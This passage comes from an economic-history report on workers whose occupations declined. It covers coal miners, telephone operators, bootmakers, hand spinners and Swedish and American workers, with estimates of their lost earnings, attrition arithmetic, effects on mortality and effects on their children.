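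Job security accounts for most of the estimated cost. A German coal worker could expect to lose a job about once in 37 years, and a similar worker outside coal about once in seven. If jobs outside coal had been as secure as coal jobs, the estimated cost would have fallen by 58 percent. If they had matched coal jobs only in pay, it would have fallen by 17 percent. Both changes together would have removed almost all of the cost, so the initial spell of unemployment contributed little by itself, partly because the model counts unemployment benefits as income.

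The 5.8 figure is less certain than the British estimates because it depends on a model that treats the risk of losing a job as constant over time and ignores voluntary job changes. When Haywood and colleagues ran the model separately for men of different ages, they got average costs of about €148,000 for those under 31, €338,000 for those aged 31 to 49 and €198,000 for those aged 50 or over. Most of these exceed the overall estimate, which suggests that the result is sensitive to how the model groups people. It makes sense that middle-aged workers lose most, though, since they have reached high pay and have many years left to work.

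The recent German phase-out of coal power has so far hurt power station workers more than miners. Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, studied the period from 2015 to 2019, when the government had begun closing lignite plants but had not yet passed a law with support for workers. The annual earnings of electricity and mining workers fell by 8.6 percent relative to those of workers in other industries, and almost all of the fall was among electricity workers. Many of those who left a closing plant found jobs at greener firms in the same district, but for lower pay.

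### Why the losses differed

Miners' losses depended heavily on whether they could find another coal job. *The Cost of Job Loss for Coal Miners in Turkey* (Ayhan and Lehmann, 2026) examines mass layoffs between 2012 and 2021, when other Turkish mines were still hiring. Miners who found work at another mine had little or no lasting pay loss. Those who left coal earned about 18 percent less per day, or 26 to 30 percent less if they had worked underground. Employers may have rehired the better miners, which would exaggerate the difference, but that would not obviously explain why the loss was largest among underground miners, whose skills are the hardest to use elsewhere.

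| Country and study | Pay in work outside coal | Total loss in years of former pay | Period the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Rud and colleagues | 40% lower at first, 20% lower after 15 years | 3.9 to 6.0 | 15 years |
| United States, Colmer and colleagues | about 30% lower | 1.6 | 8 years, including people who kept coal jobs |
| Germany, Haywood and colleagues | 27% lower on starting | 5.8 | rest of working life, from a model |
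| Turkey, Ayhan and Lehmann | about 18% lower | about 1 | 5 years |

The totals exaggerate the differences between miners' experiences because they cover different periods and groups of people. The pay cuts miners took on leaving coal are easier to compare, and were fairly similar in Britain, the United States and Germany. Countries differed more in how many miners found work. Turkish miners' employment fell by 85 percentage points right after a layoff, roughly as steep a drop as in Britain, but five years later it was only 10 to 12 points below its earlier level. In Britain, displaced miners were still far less likely than other workers to have a job many years later.

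British pits closed quickly, no other pits were hiring, and the worst closures came when unemployment was high across the country. American coal workers, by contrast, lost their jobs during a long economic expansion, and many could move to another mine. Over the eight years, they spent more time than the control group working for a new employer in the same industry, which offset a little of their other losses.

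The German estimate suggests that displaced coal miners there also suffered large losses, but employers dismissed few people. The loss per displaced worker can therefore be large even when the total harm to the workforce is small, though in Britain both were large.

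## When does an occupation shrink without dismissals?

An occupation can shrink without dismissals if its jobs disappear no faster than its workers leave on their own. British coal mining lost about 15 percent of its jobs a year, far faster than miners retired or died, so most of the job losses displaced workers. American telephone exchanges could shrink even faster while dismissing few people, because young operators were always leaving.

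Attrition is harder to study than displacement because nobody records the people an employer decides not to hire. The best evidence comes from Swedish population registers and complete British census returns. Evidence on the largest case, British hand spinning, covers much of the country, but it describes villages and contains little about individual women.

### The arithmetic of attrition

Suppose a share q of the workforce leaves each year and the employer hires nobody. After t years, the share still there is:

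Share remaining = (1 − q)^t

According to AT&T's memos, operator turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. At that rate, without new hiring, 100 operators would become 60 after one year, 36 after two and about 22 after three. The company's engineers expected dialling to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent, and preparing a city for the change took two or three years. In theory, an exchange that stopped hiring when preparations began could almost reach that reduction by the cutover without dismissing anyone.

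With annual turnover of 5 percent and no replacement hiring, an occupation takes about 31 years to shrink by 80 percent. The table shows how quickly the need for dismissals grows as turnover falls.

| Yearly turnover | Left of 100 workers after 3 years | Dismissals needed to reach 20 workers in 3 years | Years to reach 20 workers with no dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 51 | 31 | 7 |
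| 10% | 73 | 53 | 15 |
| 5% | 86 | 66 | 31 |
| 2.5% | 93 | 73 | 64 |

The last row is roughly the rate at which deaths and retirements alone would thin a workforce with an even spread of ages.

Real exchanges could not follow the formula exactly, because callers needed operators until the machines took over. An exchange that had let 78 of its 100 operators leave before then could not have answered most of its calls. It needed temporary staff, overtime or transfers, or it had to keep hiring and dismiss people afterwards. Attrition works more easily when the work disappears in stages. At the exchange that the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed from 1925 to 1930, the number of operators fell by about 15 percent a year, and turnover of 20 percent would have been enough to achieve this without dismissals.

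### Who is left at the end

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose instead that 75 of the 100 operators are young women with a 50 percent chance of leaving each year, and the other 25 are career operators with a 10 percent chance. Overall turnover starts at 40 percent, as before. After three years without hiring, about 9 of the young women and 18 of the career operators remain. The simple formula predicts only 22 operators in total. Career operators now make up two-thirds of the staff instead of a quarter. If the new equipment needs only 20 people, the company must dismiss seven or eight, and most of the remaining operators had planned to stay.

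An employer can shrink mostly by attrition and still seriously harm a minority of its workers. Those who remain longest tend to be older, more committed to the job and harder to place elsewhere. This fits the finding that American operators aged 26 or over were less likely to be working at all ten years later if their city had cut over.

Turnover also depends on whether other employers are hiring. People hold on to their jobs in a slump, so an employer that counted on 40 percent leaving may find that few do, at a time when dismissed workers are least likely to find other work.

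Attrition also moves part of the cost to later cohorts. How much they lost differed greatly between English bootmaking and British hand spinning.

### English bootmakers

About 220,000 people in England, roughly one worker in thirty, made boots and shoes in 1851, according to the economics newsletter Platypus Economics. There were still about 213,000 in 1911, but the economic historian Hillary Vipond found that machines had replaced most of the original jobs by then.

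Ordinary census tables put everyone in bootmaking under one heading. In *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2020) used the individual returns to sort 1.16 million bootmakers, about nine-tenths of those in England between 1851 and 1911, by the task they did. Some titles belonged to the old craft, such as cordwainer (a shoemaker) and binder (a woman who sewed together the leather pieces of the upper). Others, such as riveter and sewing machinist, existed only because of the new methods. Her later paper uses more than 170 million census records. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, gives a loss of 152,000 artisan jobs and a gain of 144,000 new ones.

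Complete census returns also let researchers distinguish displacement from attrition. If machines had driven out working bootmakers, many of the men who were 30 at one census would have left the trade by the next, when they were 40. If the trade had stopped recruiting, the 40-year-olds would still be there but the 20-year-olds would be missing. Vipond concludes that working bootmakers were rarely displaced and that the artisan trade declined because young men stopped entering it. Commentators now worry about a similar drop in young people entering office jobs.

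The arithmetic supports Vipond's conclusion. If nearly all the bootmakers of 1851 were artisans, the loss of 152,000 jobs by 1911 was a decline of about 2 percent a year. Deaths and retirements would have removed slightly more workers than that each year, so the old trade could have shrunk this fast while still taking on a few apprentices.

Vipond thinks that slow adoption of the machines and lasting demand for boots protected the working artisans. A Leicester manufacturer was using a machine to sew soles by about 1858, according to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, and the machine's makers leased it out, so factories did not have to buy one. The trade still took several decades to change over. Workers fought the machines, and in at least one district thousands went on strike for more than a year. Workers using the new machines produced more than four times as much as hand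 workers, but boots became cheaper and people bought more of them. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the change was slow enough for older workers to reach the end of their careers, and that a faster change might not have let them.

Women probably fared worse than men. The sewing machine replaced binders directly, and nearly every county lost 90 percent of them. Spread evenly from 1858 to 1911, that fall would have been about 4 percent a year, but Vipond describes it as much steeper at the start. A binder could in principle become a sewing machinist, but binders had worked all over England and the machinists' jobs were mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Vipond's preliminary estimate in 2020 was that the machines had made about 30,000 women in the trade unemployed. The finding about incumbents is based on what young men did, so it may not apply to binders.

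The British census did not ask about wages, so it cannot show what the remaining artisans earned. A hand shoemaker who still called himself a shoemaker in 1881 counts as a survivor however little he earned, and the handloom weavers show that workers who stay in their occupation can do very badly. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, point out that the existing artisans did not move into the new jobs. They stayed in a craft that competed with cheaper factory boots, so their pay may well have fallen.

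### Hand spinners

Hand spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming in 1770. The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women and some of them children. They spun wool, cotton or flax at home for merchants and fitted the work around other jobs, especially farm work. In some months it was the only paid work a woman could get.

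Spinning machines replaced hand spinners first in cotton and later in wool and flax. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Few hand spinners had a regular employer who could dismiss them, but merchants stopped bringing them work. The new factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed to find other work.

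Some spinners took up handloom weaving, which was booming, but it could not have absorbed most of them. The number of cotton weavers grew by 132,000 between 1788 and 1820. Even if all the added weavers had been spinners, they would have been less than a fifth of the 700,000.

There are no unemployment statistics for the period, so Schneider collected more than 200 descriptive sources and counted what they recorded about women's work. Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured England around 1770, reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. A royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes across the country in 1834, and 1,563 replied. Women had little or irregular work in 34 percent of them, seasonal work in 19 percent (some parishes gave both answers), and no work in 14 percent.

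Schneider then compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey. Around 1770, more than 40 percent of these places had spinning and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

These sources are much stronger evidence that women were short of work in the 1830s than of why. The population had nearly doubled since 1770, so more women were looking for jobs, and farming had problems of its own after the war with France ended in 1815. Schneider's best reply to these other explanations is that several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The matched places also help by ruling out the possibility that the two surveys simply covered different kinds of village.

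The evidence on timing is less clear. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects on women and their households to the 1780s. Yet Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797, found only a few places where work was scarce or seasonal. He covered fewer places than Young and may have missed the worst-affected ones, but most of the damage probably came after the machines had spread from cotton to wool and flax.

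The women without work in the 1834 replies were largely the daughters and granddaughters of hand spinners, since a woman who was spinning at 25 in 1770 would have been 89 by then. Attrition over sixty years would have removed nearly all the original spinners anyway, but the women who came after them still lacked work because too little had replaced hand spinning.

Earlier historians mostly played this down. Schneider and Vipond cite J. H. Clapham, who wrote in 1926 that other rural work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and others who had depended on spinning for a living suffered severely. He gave no evidence that other work had replaced it, and the parish replies strongly suggest that it had not.

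### Why the outcomes differed

The two industries differed most in how far each worker's output rose.

| | Bootmakers, 1851–1911 | Hand spinners, about 1770–1834 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trade at the start | 220,000 | 700,000 |
| Rise in output per worker | more than 4 times | more than 100 times |
| New jobs in the industry | 144,000, nearly as many as the 152,000 lost | under 1% of the population in 1851, against 8% in spinning before |
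| Where the new jobs were | nearly half in two counties | factory districts |

If each worker makes four times as much, customers must buy four times as much to keep everyone employed. Boot buyers came close to that. Yarn buyers would have needed to buy more than a hundred times as much, and even the huge growth of the cotton trade fell far short of that.

Distance doesn't fully explain the difference, because in both industries the old work was widespread and the new work was concentrated in a few places. A male bootmaker could keep working in his own village while his son looked for work elsewhere, but a spinner had no work once her merchant stopped coming, and she could seldom move to a mill town without her husband.

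Hiring also mattered, because men and boys took more than half the jobs in the new textile factories, although women had done nearly all the spinning. Much of the difference between the two industries may be a difference between men and women. Like the spinners, the women who bound boots lost work that had been spread across almost every county, and they had to move to find the work that replaced it.

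### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Swedish registers show what individual workers earned over a career, which historical censuses do not. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used these registers to add up the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of everyone in Sweden aged 25 to 36 who had a job in 1985. They compared people whose occupation later declined with people of the same sex, age, education, county and income whose occupation did not.

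The economists matched Swedish job titles to the US government's handbook of occupations and counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. By this definition, 13 percent of Swedish employees were in declining occupations in 1985, including typists, office telephone operators and clothing seamstresses. The handbook also contained official forecasts from 1986, which let the economists separate expected declines from unexpected ones.

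Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total than the control group and worked about 2 percent less. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 percent less and worked about 1 percent less. Edin and colleagues argue that the true losses were probably smaller still, because new technology tends to raise pay in occupations that do not decline, which widens the gap.

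For comparison, American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost about 12 percent of what they would otherwise have earned over twenty years. The gap is mainly because the American figure covers only people who lost a job, while the Swedish figure covers everyone in the occupation, including those who never faced dismissal. Much of an occupation's decline can happen without dismissals. Over nearly three decades, employment in the declining Swedish occupations grew 20 to 40 log points (roughly 18 to 33 percent) less than in others. That is a difference of at most about 1.4 percent a year, which retirements alone could have covered.

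Many workers changed occupations, and most of those who did found other work at similar pay. If employment growth in an occupation was 10 percent lower, a worker was roughly 7 to 9.5 percent less likely to still be in it in 2013, but earned only 0.8 to 1.3 percent less over the whole period.

Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range in 1985 did much worse. They lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings, nearly as much as workers lose in a mass layoff.

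This result is the opposite of what the economists' simplest model predicts. In that model people can change occupation freely, so the best typists should lose most when typing declines. The worst typists can become bad cashiers and lose little, but the best typists are unlikely all to be the best cashiers too. Edin and colleagues explain the result by assuming that changing occupation takes time, and takes longest for people who will be least good at the new work. They also allow for dismissals, which push out low earners who would have preferred to stay, while high earners leave when it suits them. This fits the evidence that the worst-paid workers were more likely to leave than those in the middle. But the model is an interpretation, and other explanations, such as employers dismissing their weakest workers first, would produce a similar pattern.

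Workers spent about a third of the lost working time unemployed and just under a tenth retraining. Losses grew during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008. Older workers, whom the economists studied separately, retired slightly earlier.

The study uses excellent registers, but it is a weak guide to what happens when occupations vanish. Few of the declining occupations disappeared, and an occupation that shrinks by a quarter keeps most of its jobs. Sweden's strong unions and generous retraining may also make the results less applicable elsewhere, although the same economists found similarly modest losses in the United States, with less precise estimates.

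### American craftsmen and machine operatives

Factory work in the United States underwent a larger change between 1850 and 1940. Machines took over much of skilled craftsmen's work, and later needed fewer people to run them. In *Occupational Switching During the Second Industrial Revolution*, Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) used linked censuses to see where millions of manufacturing workers were a decade later. They sorted jobs into labourers, operatives (who ran machines), craftsmen and "corporate" workers such as clerks, managers and engineers.

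The table shows the share of each starting group who held each kind of job ten years later. It leaves out those who had gone into farming.

| Starting job and later job | Aged 20–29, 1860–80 | Aged 20–29, 1910–40 | Aged 45–69, 1860–80 | Aged 45–69, 1910–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsman, still a craftsman | 60.4% | 49.2% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Craftsman, now in corporate work | 11.2% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
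| Craftsman, now a labourer | 1.6% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| Operative, now a labourer | 2.8% | 11.4% | 2.7% | 14.0% |

The craft shrank by attrition, as older craftsmen mostly stayed and younger ones left. Many of the young moved up into office jobs, but the share who became labourers rose more than fivefold, so leaving early did not guarantee a better job.

Older operatives fared worst. Their chance of becoming a labourer rose from under 3 percent to 14 percent. Hobijn and Kaplan suggest that skill with one particular machine was harder to use in other jobs than a craft, and that men in their fifties had little time to learn new skills. Farming had also become a less common alternative. Half of the craftsmen who changed occupation in the 1860 figures had become farmers, compared with fewer than one in ten by 1940.

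These figures do not distinguish men who lost their jobs from men who quit for something better. They also appear to cover only people still working ten years later, so they would leave out older craftsmen who had stopped working. The high share of older craftsmen who kept their craft therefore probably makes that generation's experience look better than it was.

Where people went also depended on race. In Davidson College's interview *Can the Industrial Revolution Prepare Us for the AI Era?* (2025), a researcher describes following American workers in routine manual jobs for ten or twenty years. White workers were much more likely to move up into well-paid analytical work, while Black workers were much more likely to move into heavier, worse-paid jobs. The gap narrowed over the twentieth century but did not close. The researcher suspects that schooling, location and discrimination all contributed,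 but could not establish from the study how much each mattered.

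## Did losing the occupation shorten workers' lives?

Losing a long-held job probably shortens men's lives. Their risk of death rises most in the first few years and stays slightly higher for decades. The evidence is strong for men who lost jobs in mass layoffs and plant closures since about 1980, and less consistent for women. Only one large study covers people whose whole occupation declined. The modern results are at best a rough guide to what happened to miners, handloom weavers, operators and lamplighters.

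### Pennsylvania's mass layoffs

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania payroll records to Social Security records of deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006. They studied 21,573 men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 workers. They counted a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce a year later was at least 30 percent below its peak. Of the 7,256 displaced men, nearly three in ten had worked in steel.

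About 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year between 1987 and 1993, compared with 3.7 among men who were not displaced. Between 2000 and 2006, the rates were 11.9 and 10.3. After adjusting for age and earlier earnings, the economists estimate that displaced men's death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected just after the job loss and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later.

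If the increase in his death rate lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The loss was smaller for men displaced in their fifties, because they had fewer years left at higher risk and their death rates rose by a smaller proportion. For men displaced after 60, the long-run effect was close to zero.

Firms may lay off their least healthy workers. To check whether this explained the higher death rate among displaced men, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, as economists had done for earnings. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of displacement by about 30 percentage points, so they divided the gap in deaths between these firms and stable ones by 0.3. The result was similar in size to their main estimate, which suggests that the selection of sicker men for layoff explains little of that estimate. Unions and seniority rules also limited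 whom many of these firms could lay off.

The estimates may still be too high for displaced workers in general, because Pennsylvania was in a severe recession. They also cover only men, since too few women in the records had held such stable jobs.

The finding seems to conflict with evidence that death rates fall during recessions. But most people keep their jobs in a recession, and some work shorter hours and have more time to look after their health. A displaced steelworker usually found another job, so he had little extra leisure, and he earned much less for years.

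Measures of lost earnings leave out these deaths. The average man in the study lost about $200,000 in discounted lifetime earnings. At a conventional value of $5 million per life, 1.5 years of life is worth about $100,000. Whether to add the two figures depends on why men died earlier. If they simply had less money to spend on their health, adding the figures would count part of the loss twice. If stress or lost status killed them, the shorter life is a separate loss. Sullivan and von Wachter think most of the $100,000 should be added, because Americans pay only a small share of their medical costs directly.

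### Plant closures in Europe

When a plant closes, everyone loses their job, so the employer cannot choose to lay off the sick. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 Danish men whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002. They weighted a much larger control group to match these men on earlier health, income, work history and other characteristics.

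The table shows how much higher the risk of death was for the displaced men, counting all deaths from the closure to the end of each period. Browning and Heinesen defined high unemployment as a local rate above 9 percent.

| Period after closure | All displaced men | High local unemployment | Low local unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 84% | 152% | 36% |
| First 4 years | 36% | 58% | 19% |
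| First 10 years | 17% | 24% | 12% |
| First 20 years | 10% | 12% | 10% |

These percentages look alarming partly because few men of working age die each year. Of 10,000 men like those in the study, 137 would die within four years of a closure, compared with 101 if their plants had stayed open. Over twenty years, the figures are 1,167 and 1,056. The gap widens from 36 deaths to 111, so job loss did more than bring forward deaths that were about to happen anyway.

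The Danish effects are about half the size of the American ones. Browning and Heinesen find this unsurprising, since Danish workers lost much less pay and had a stronger welfare state and public health care. The Danes' earnings were 13 percent lower in the year of the closure and 8.5 percent lower ten years later. In Pennsylvania the drop was about 40 percent at first and about 15 percent after eleven years.

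Dutch results are similar to the Danish ones. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reports that firm closures raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, after allowing for earlier death rates at the same firms. In Denmark the rise over four years was about 0.3 points for men in their forties and 1.0 for men aged 50 to 60.

Other studies found weaker effects. A study of Swedish closures in 1987 and 1988 found that men's risk of death was 44 percent higher in the first four years but no higher after that, and that women's overall risk did not rise. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Finnish study that found no effect on deaths and a Norwegian one that found a somewhat higher risk.

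The differences have several likely causes. Countries differ in how much pay displaced workers lose and in how well benefits replace it. Some studies include people who left firms that were shrinking rather than closing, where employers can choose whom to dismiss. Deaths are rare, so a small study can easily miss a modest long-run effect. The Danish figures suggest that the state of the local economy also matters, at least in the early years.

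### When the whole occupation declines

These studies cover people who lost jobs, whatever happened to their occupations. *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline* (Hernnäs, 2026) comes closer to this report's question by examining deaths among people in Sweden whose 1985 occupation later shrank unexpectedly, whether or not they lost their jobs. Their risk of dying early was higher than that of similar workers in other occupations, by 6 to 19 percent of the average risk.

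Hernnäs's 2024 manuscript explains why the range is so wide. Sweden revised its occupational codes in the mid-1990s and merged many declining occupations into broader groups, so Swedish records don't reliably show which occupations shrank. Hernnäs therefore identified declining occupations from American figures, as Edin and colleagues did in their study of earnings. Among 875,101 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, those in declining occupations were 0.32 percentage points more likely to die by 2015. Dividing this by the average risk of 5.8 percent gives the 6 percent estimate.

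Some occupations that shrank in America did not shrink in Sweden, which dilutes the comparison. An American decline raised the chance of a recorded Swedish decline by only about 30 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a decline in Sweden is:

Rise in risk of death = 0.32 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

That is about 19 percent of the average risk. But the Swedish codes place 39 percent of these workers in declining occupations, which is too high. If many of them are misclassified, dividing by 0.30 overcorrects, so the lower estimate is safer. That estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 percent.

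Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation were affected most, and they also lost the most earnings in Edin and colleagues' study. Their risk of death was about 16 percent higher by the method that gives the lower estimate, though this figure is imprecise. Hernnäs found little effect on people who were 37 or older in 1985, perhaps because many retired before most of the decline.

These occupations don't seem to have been deadlier from the start. People who worked in them in 1960 were no more likely to die over the next 25 years than people in other occupations, and the men may have been less likely to.

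Hernnäs also estimated how much of the extra risk came from losing work. A higher chance of being without a job accounted for about a quarter of the gap in deaths, and higher death rates among people still in work accounted for about 65 percent. This suggests that a declining occupation can harm people who are never dismissed. However, these shares are of the raw gap of 1.6 percentage points, which is not adjusted for the fact that declining occupations employed more men and less educated people. Some of the 65 percent probably reflects those differences.

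### Income, insurance, stress and drinking

Lower income is the explanation that researchers have tested most directly. In the Pennsylvania records, men who earned 10 percent less had death rates about 5 percent higher. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent, which would predict a 7.5 to 10 percent rise in death rates, or 50 to 75 percent of the long-run effect. Less stable earnings could explain roughly another fifth. After Sullivan and von Wachter accounted for changes in each man's earnings, the remaining effect of the layoff was too small to distinguish from zero.

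That still doesn't prove low pay kills, because depression, for example, could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life. The economists therefore compared groups of men whose pay losses depended on their old industry or employer, and so should have had less to do with their health. Groups that lost more pay also had larger increases in deaths, but the relationship was 40 to 50 percent weaker than between individuals.

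Lottery wins offer another test of whether money affects health, since a person's health doesn't affect whether they win. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study in which winnings improved health, but Hernnäs cites a later one in which they did not reduce deaths. Losing pay may also harm health in ways that missing out on a windfall does not, since a pay cut often comes with a lower-status job.

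Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, so losing a job can mean losing it. Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance and could not test whether losing it contributed to the deaths. Deaths also rose after job loss in Denmark and Sweden, where health care is public, so lost insurance cannot be the whole explanation. It may account for some of the difference between the American and Danish results.

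The causes of death point to stress and drinking. Over the first four years, displaced Danish men's risk of dying was 54 percent higher from circulatory disease, 62 percent higher from alcohol-related disease and 86 percent higher from suicide. Their risk of dying from cancer, which usually develops slowly, did not clearly change. The exact increases for suicide and alcohol-related disease are uncertain because they are based on only 35 and 40 deaths among the displaced men.

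Swedish hospital records support the drinking explanation. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found more alcohol-related hospital stays among both men and women in the twelve years after a closure, and more stays for self-harm and traffic accidents among men. *Alcohol related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015) also reports more alcohol-related hospital stays and deaths for both sexes, though its estimates are smaller than earlier ones.

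Hospital records give less consistent evidence on stress. Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006), in *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, concluded that displacement in Denmark did not lead to hospital stays for stress-related disease, and Eliason and Storrie found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Browning and Heinesen also found almost no increase in hospital stays for circulatory disease, even though more men died of it. They suggest that stress mostly affects people who are already vulnerable and makes their illness more severe. Many people who have a fatal heart attack die before they reach hospital, so a study that counts only hospital stays can miss some of the harm.

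Occupational decline may affect men and women differently. In the Swedish occupations that declined, men had more deaths from circulatory disease, while women had more from alcohol, drugs and suicide. Women's risk of these deaths was 0.20 percentage points higher, on an average risk of 0.52 percent. This is one of Hernnäs's more precise estimates, but the difference between women and men was not statistically significant.

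### Miners

Pennsylvania's steelworkers are probably the closest match in these studies to British miners, who lost even more pay. Fifteen years after they left the pits, the miners' total earnings were still about 30 percent below the control group's. If pay and deaths were related as they were in Pennsylvania, a loss of that size would raise death rates by about 15 percent. Many miners also lost their jobs where unemployment was high, and in Denmark high unemployment made the early effects of job loss much worse. But the miners kept free health care, and the Pennsylvania relationship may overstate the effect of pay.

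This estimate leaves out the danger of mining itself. A man who left the pit no longer risked roof falls or explosions, and he stopped breathing in coal dust. The dust already in his lungs could go on harming him for decades, however. The overall effect of a closure was therefore:

Change in risk of death = extra risk from losing the job − accident and dust risk avoided

Losing a mining job could raise or lower a man's risk of death, and the effect could change over time. His risk of an accident underground ended the day he left. The benefit of breathing less dust would have taken years to appear, while the Danish results suggest that the harm from job loss was greatest at the start.

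Comparing former miners with factory workers would exaggerate the harm of losing the job, because many miners would have died early of lung disease even if their pits had stayed open. A better test would compare miners whose pits closed early with miners of the same age and years underground whose pits closed later. Causes of death would help to separate the effects of job loss, such as more suicides and alcohol-related deaths, from those of leaving mining, such as fewer fatal accidents. Sickness benefit records are much less useful, because they include some people who were in effect unemployed.

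### Handloom weavers

The modern estimates are an even poorer guide to handloom weavers, who mostly stayed in the trade while their pay collapsed. Displaced workers in Denmark and Pennsylvania could normally still buy enough food, but by the early 1820s a weaver's weekly pay bought less than half as much food as it had around 1800. Hunger could have weakened weavers and their children, so the effect on deaths may have been larger than any in the modern records.

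It is difficult to measure whether losing the occupation shortened weavers' lives. England and Wales did not begin civil registration of deaths until 1837, after most of the fall in pay, so for earlier years historians depend mainly on parish burial registers. Burials in a weaving town could rise for many reasons. Bad harvests raised the price of bread for everyone, and dirty water and crowded housing spread disease in fast-growing towns. The first cholera epidemic reached Britain in 1831, when weavers' pay was near its lowest.

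Comparing a weaving village with a nearby farming village would largely remove the effect of harvests and bread prices, since both bought food in the same markets. Comparing weavers in villages with weavers in towns would give some idea of how much town life affected death rates. Neither comparison would remove the effect of young and healthy weavers being more likely to leave the trade, which would have raised the death rate among those who remained whatever happened to their pay.

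The official inquiries described workers' bad health but did not compare their death rates with those of other workers. Hickson's account, for example, describes old weavers in 1840 with poor sight and weak limbs, but it doesn't show how much of their condition came from low pay and how much from age or a lifetime at the loom.

### Operators and lamplighters

Feigenbaum and Gross's study of American telephone operators cannot measure deaths, because women who died between censuses drop out of the linked data. If displaced operators died more often, its results would leave out some of the women who suffered most.

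The Swedish results are the closest substitute, since office telephone operators were among the occupations that declined there. They suggest that some women may have faced a higher risk of death from alcohol or suicide. But the Swedish women were aged 25 to 36 in 1985 and most had long careers ahead of them, whereas many American operators of the 1920s expected to leave work within a few years. A similar effect is most plausible among the older career operators, who lost the most work.

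For elevator operators, researchers cannot link earnings to deaths as Sullivan and von Wachter did, because Social Security earnings files do not list occupations.

There were too few lamplighters for even perfect records to show whether losing the occupation shortened their lives. If 1 percent of New York's 500 lamplighters would normally have died each year, about 50 would have died over ten years. A 15 percent increase would add seven or eight deaths, but chance alone often moves a total of 50 by that much, so only a very large increase would be detectable.

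## What happened to the workers' children?

Children whose fathers lost a job often did slightly worse at school or earned slightly less as adults. The harm was greatest in poor families and in places with few other jobs. The best evidence comes from layoffs and plant closures since about 1980, but most of those fathers' occupations still existed. Evidence on occupations that disappeared entirely is much more limited. It is indirect for handloom weavers, somewhat better for the coalfields, and almost absent for the other trades.

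Most people in the later cohorts were not the displaced workers' children. Only 12 percent of operators in the American telephone industry were married in 1920, so few of the young women who went into offices and restaurants after a cutover could have been operators' daughters. The young men in Vipond's study who avoided bootmaking were also from a later cohort, and their fathers could have had any trade. In the coalfields the two groups overlapped, because many miners' sons expected to follow their fathers into the pit.

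### Weavers' children in the mills

Wood's estimates of handloom weavers' pay are for one person at one loom, but many weavers lived in families with several earners. *Family Response to Economic Decline*, a 1989 study by John Lyons, examines weavers' families in early nineteenth-century Lancashire. A child working at a mill gave a weaving family some income that did not depend on the price of hand-woven cloth.

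*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) reports children's pay from the wage books of Quarry Bank Mill, a large cotton mill in Cheshire. In 1851 the mill paid every part-time worker aged 8 to 12 the same 1s 3d a week. Full-time work began at 13, with weekly pay starting at 2s 6d and usually rising each year.

In 1830 a hand weaver earned 6s 3d a week, and one part-time child's wages would have added a fifth. Two part-time children and a 13-year-old would have earned 5 shillings between them, or four-fifths of a weaver's pay. But a weaver's weekly pay had fallen by 13s 9d since 1806, and replacing that would have taken the wages of eleven part-time children. The comparison is rough because the children's wages come from one rural mill twenty years later. Children in the 1820s worked much longer hours and may have earned more.

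There were also too few jobs for young children to rescue most weaving families. Factory inspectors counted 56,000 children under 13 in all textile factories in 1835, about one for every four cotton hand weavers, and many of them were not from weaving families. Teenagers probably brought in more money. At the Strutt family's cotton mills in Derbyshire, workers aged 13 to 18 made up about a third of the workforce between 1838 and 1844.

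Historians disagree about whether mills stopped hiring young children just as hand weaving collapsed. The factory inspectors' count of child workers fell from 56,000 to 33,000 between 1835 and 1838, soon after the Factory Act of 1833 restricted children's work. You and Tertzakian doubt that the fall was real. Children's share of the Strutt workforce rose from 18 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, before dropping to 11.5 percent in 1844. After correcting the 1851 census for missing cotton workers, You and Tertzakian estimate that about 58,000 children aged 8 to 12 worked in textiles that year.

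The Strutt figures are good evidence for large mills, which could afford to run schools and organise children into shifts. We can learn little from them about small Lancashire firms, which may well have stopped hiring children. The 1851 total is weaker evidence, because it comes thirteen years after the disputed fall and probably includes children who did textile work at home.

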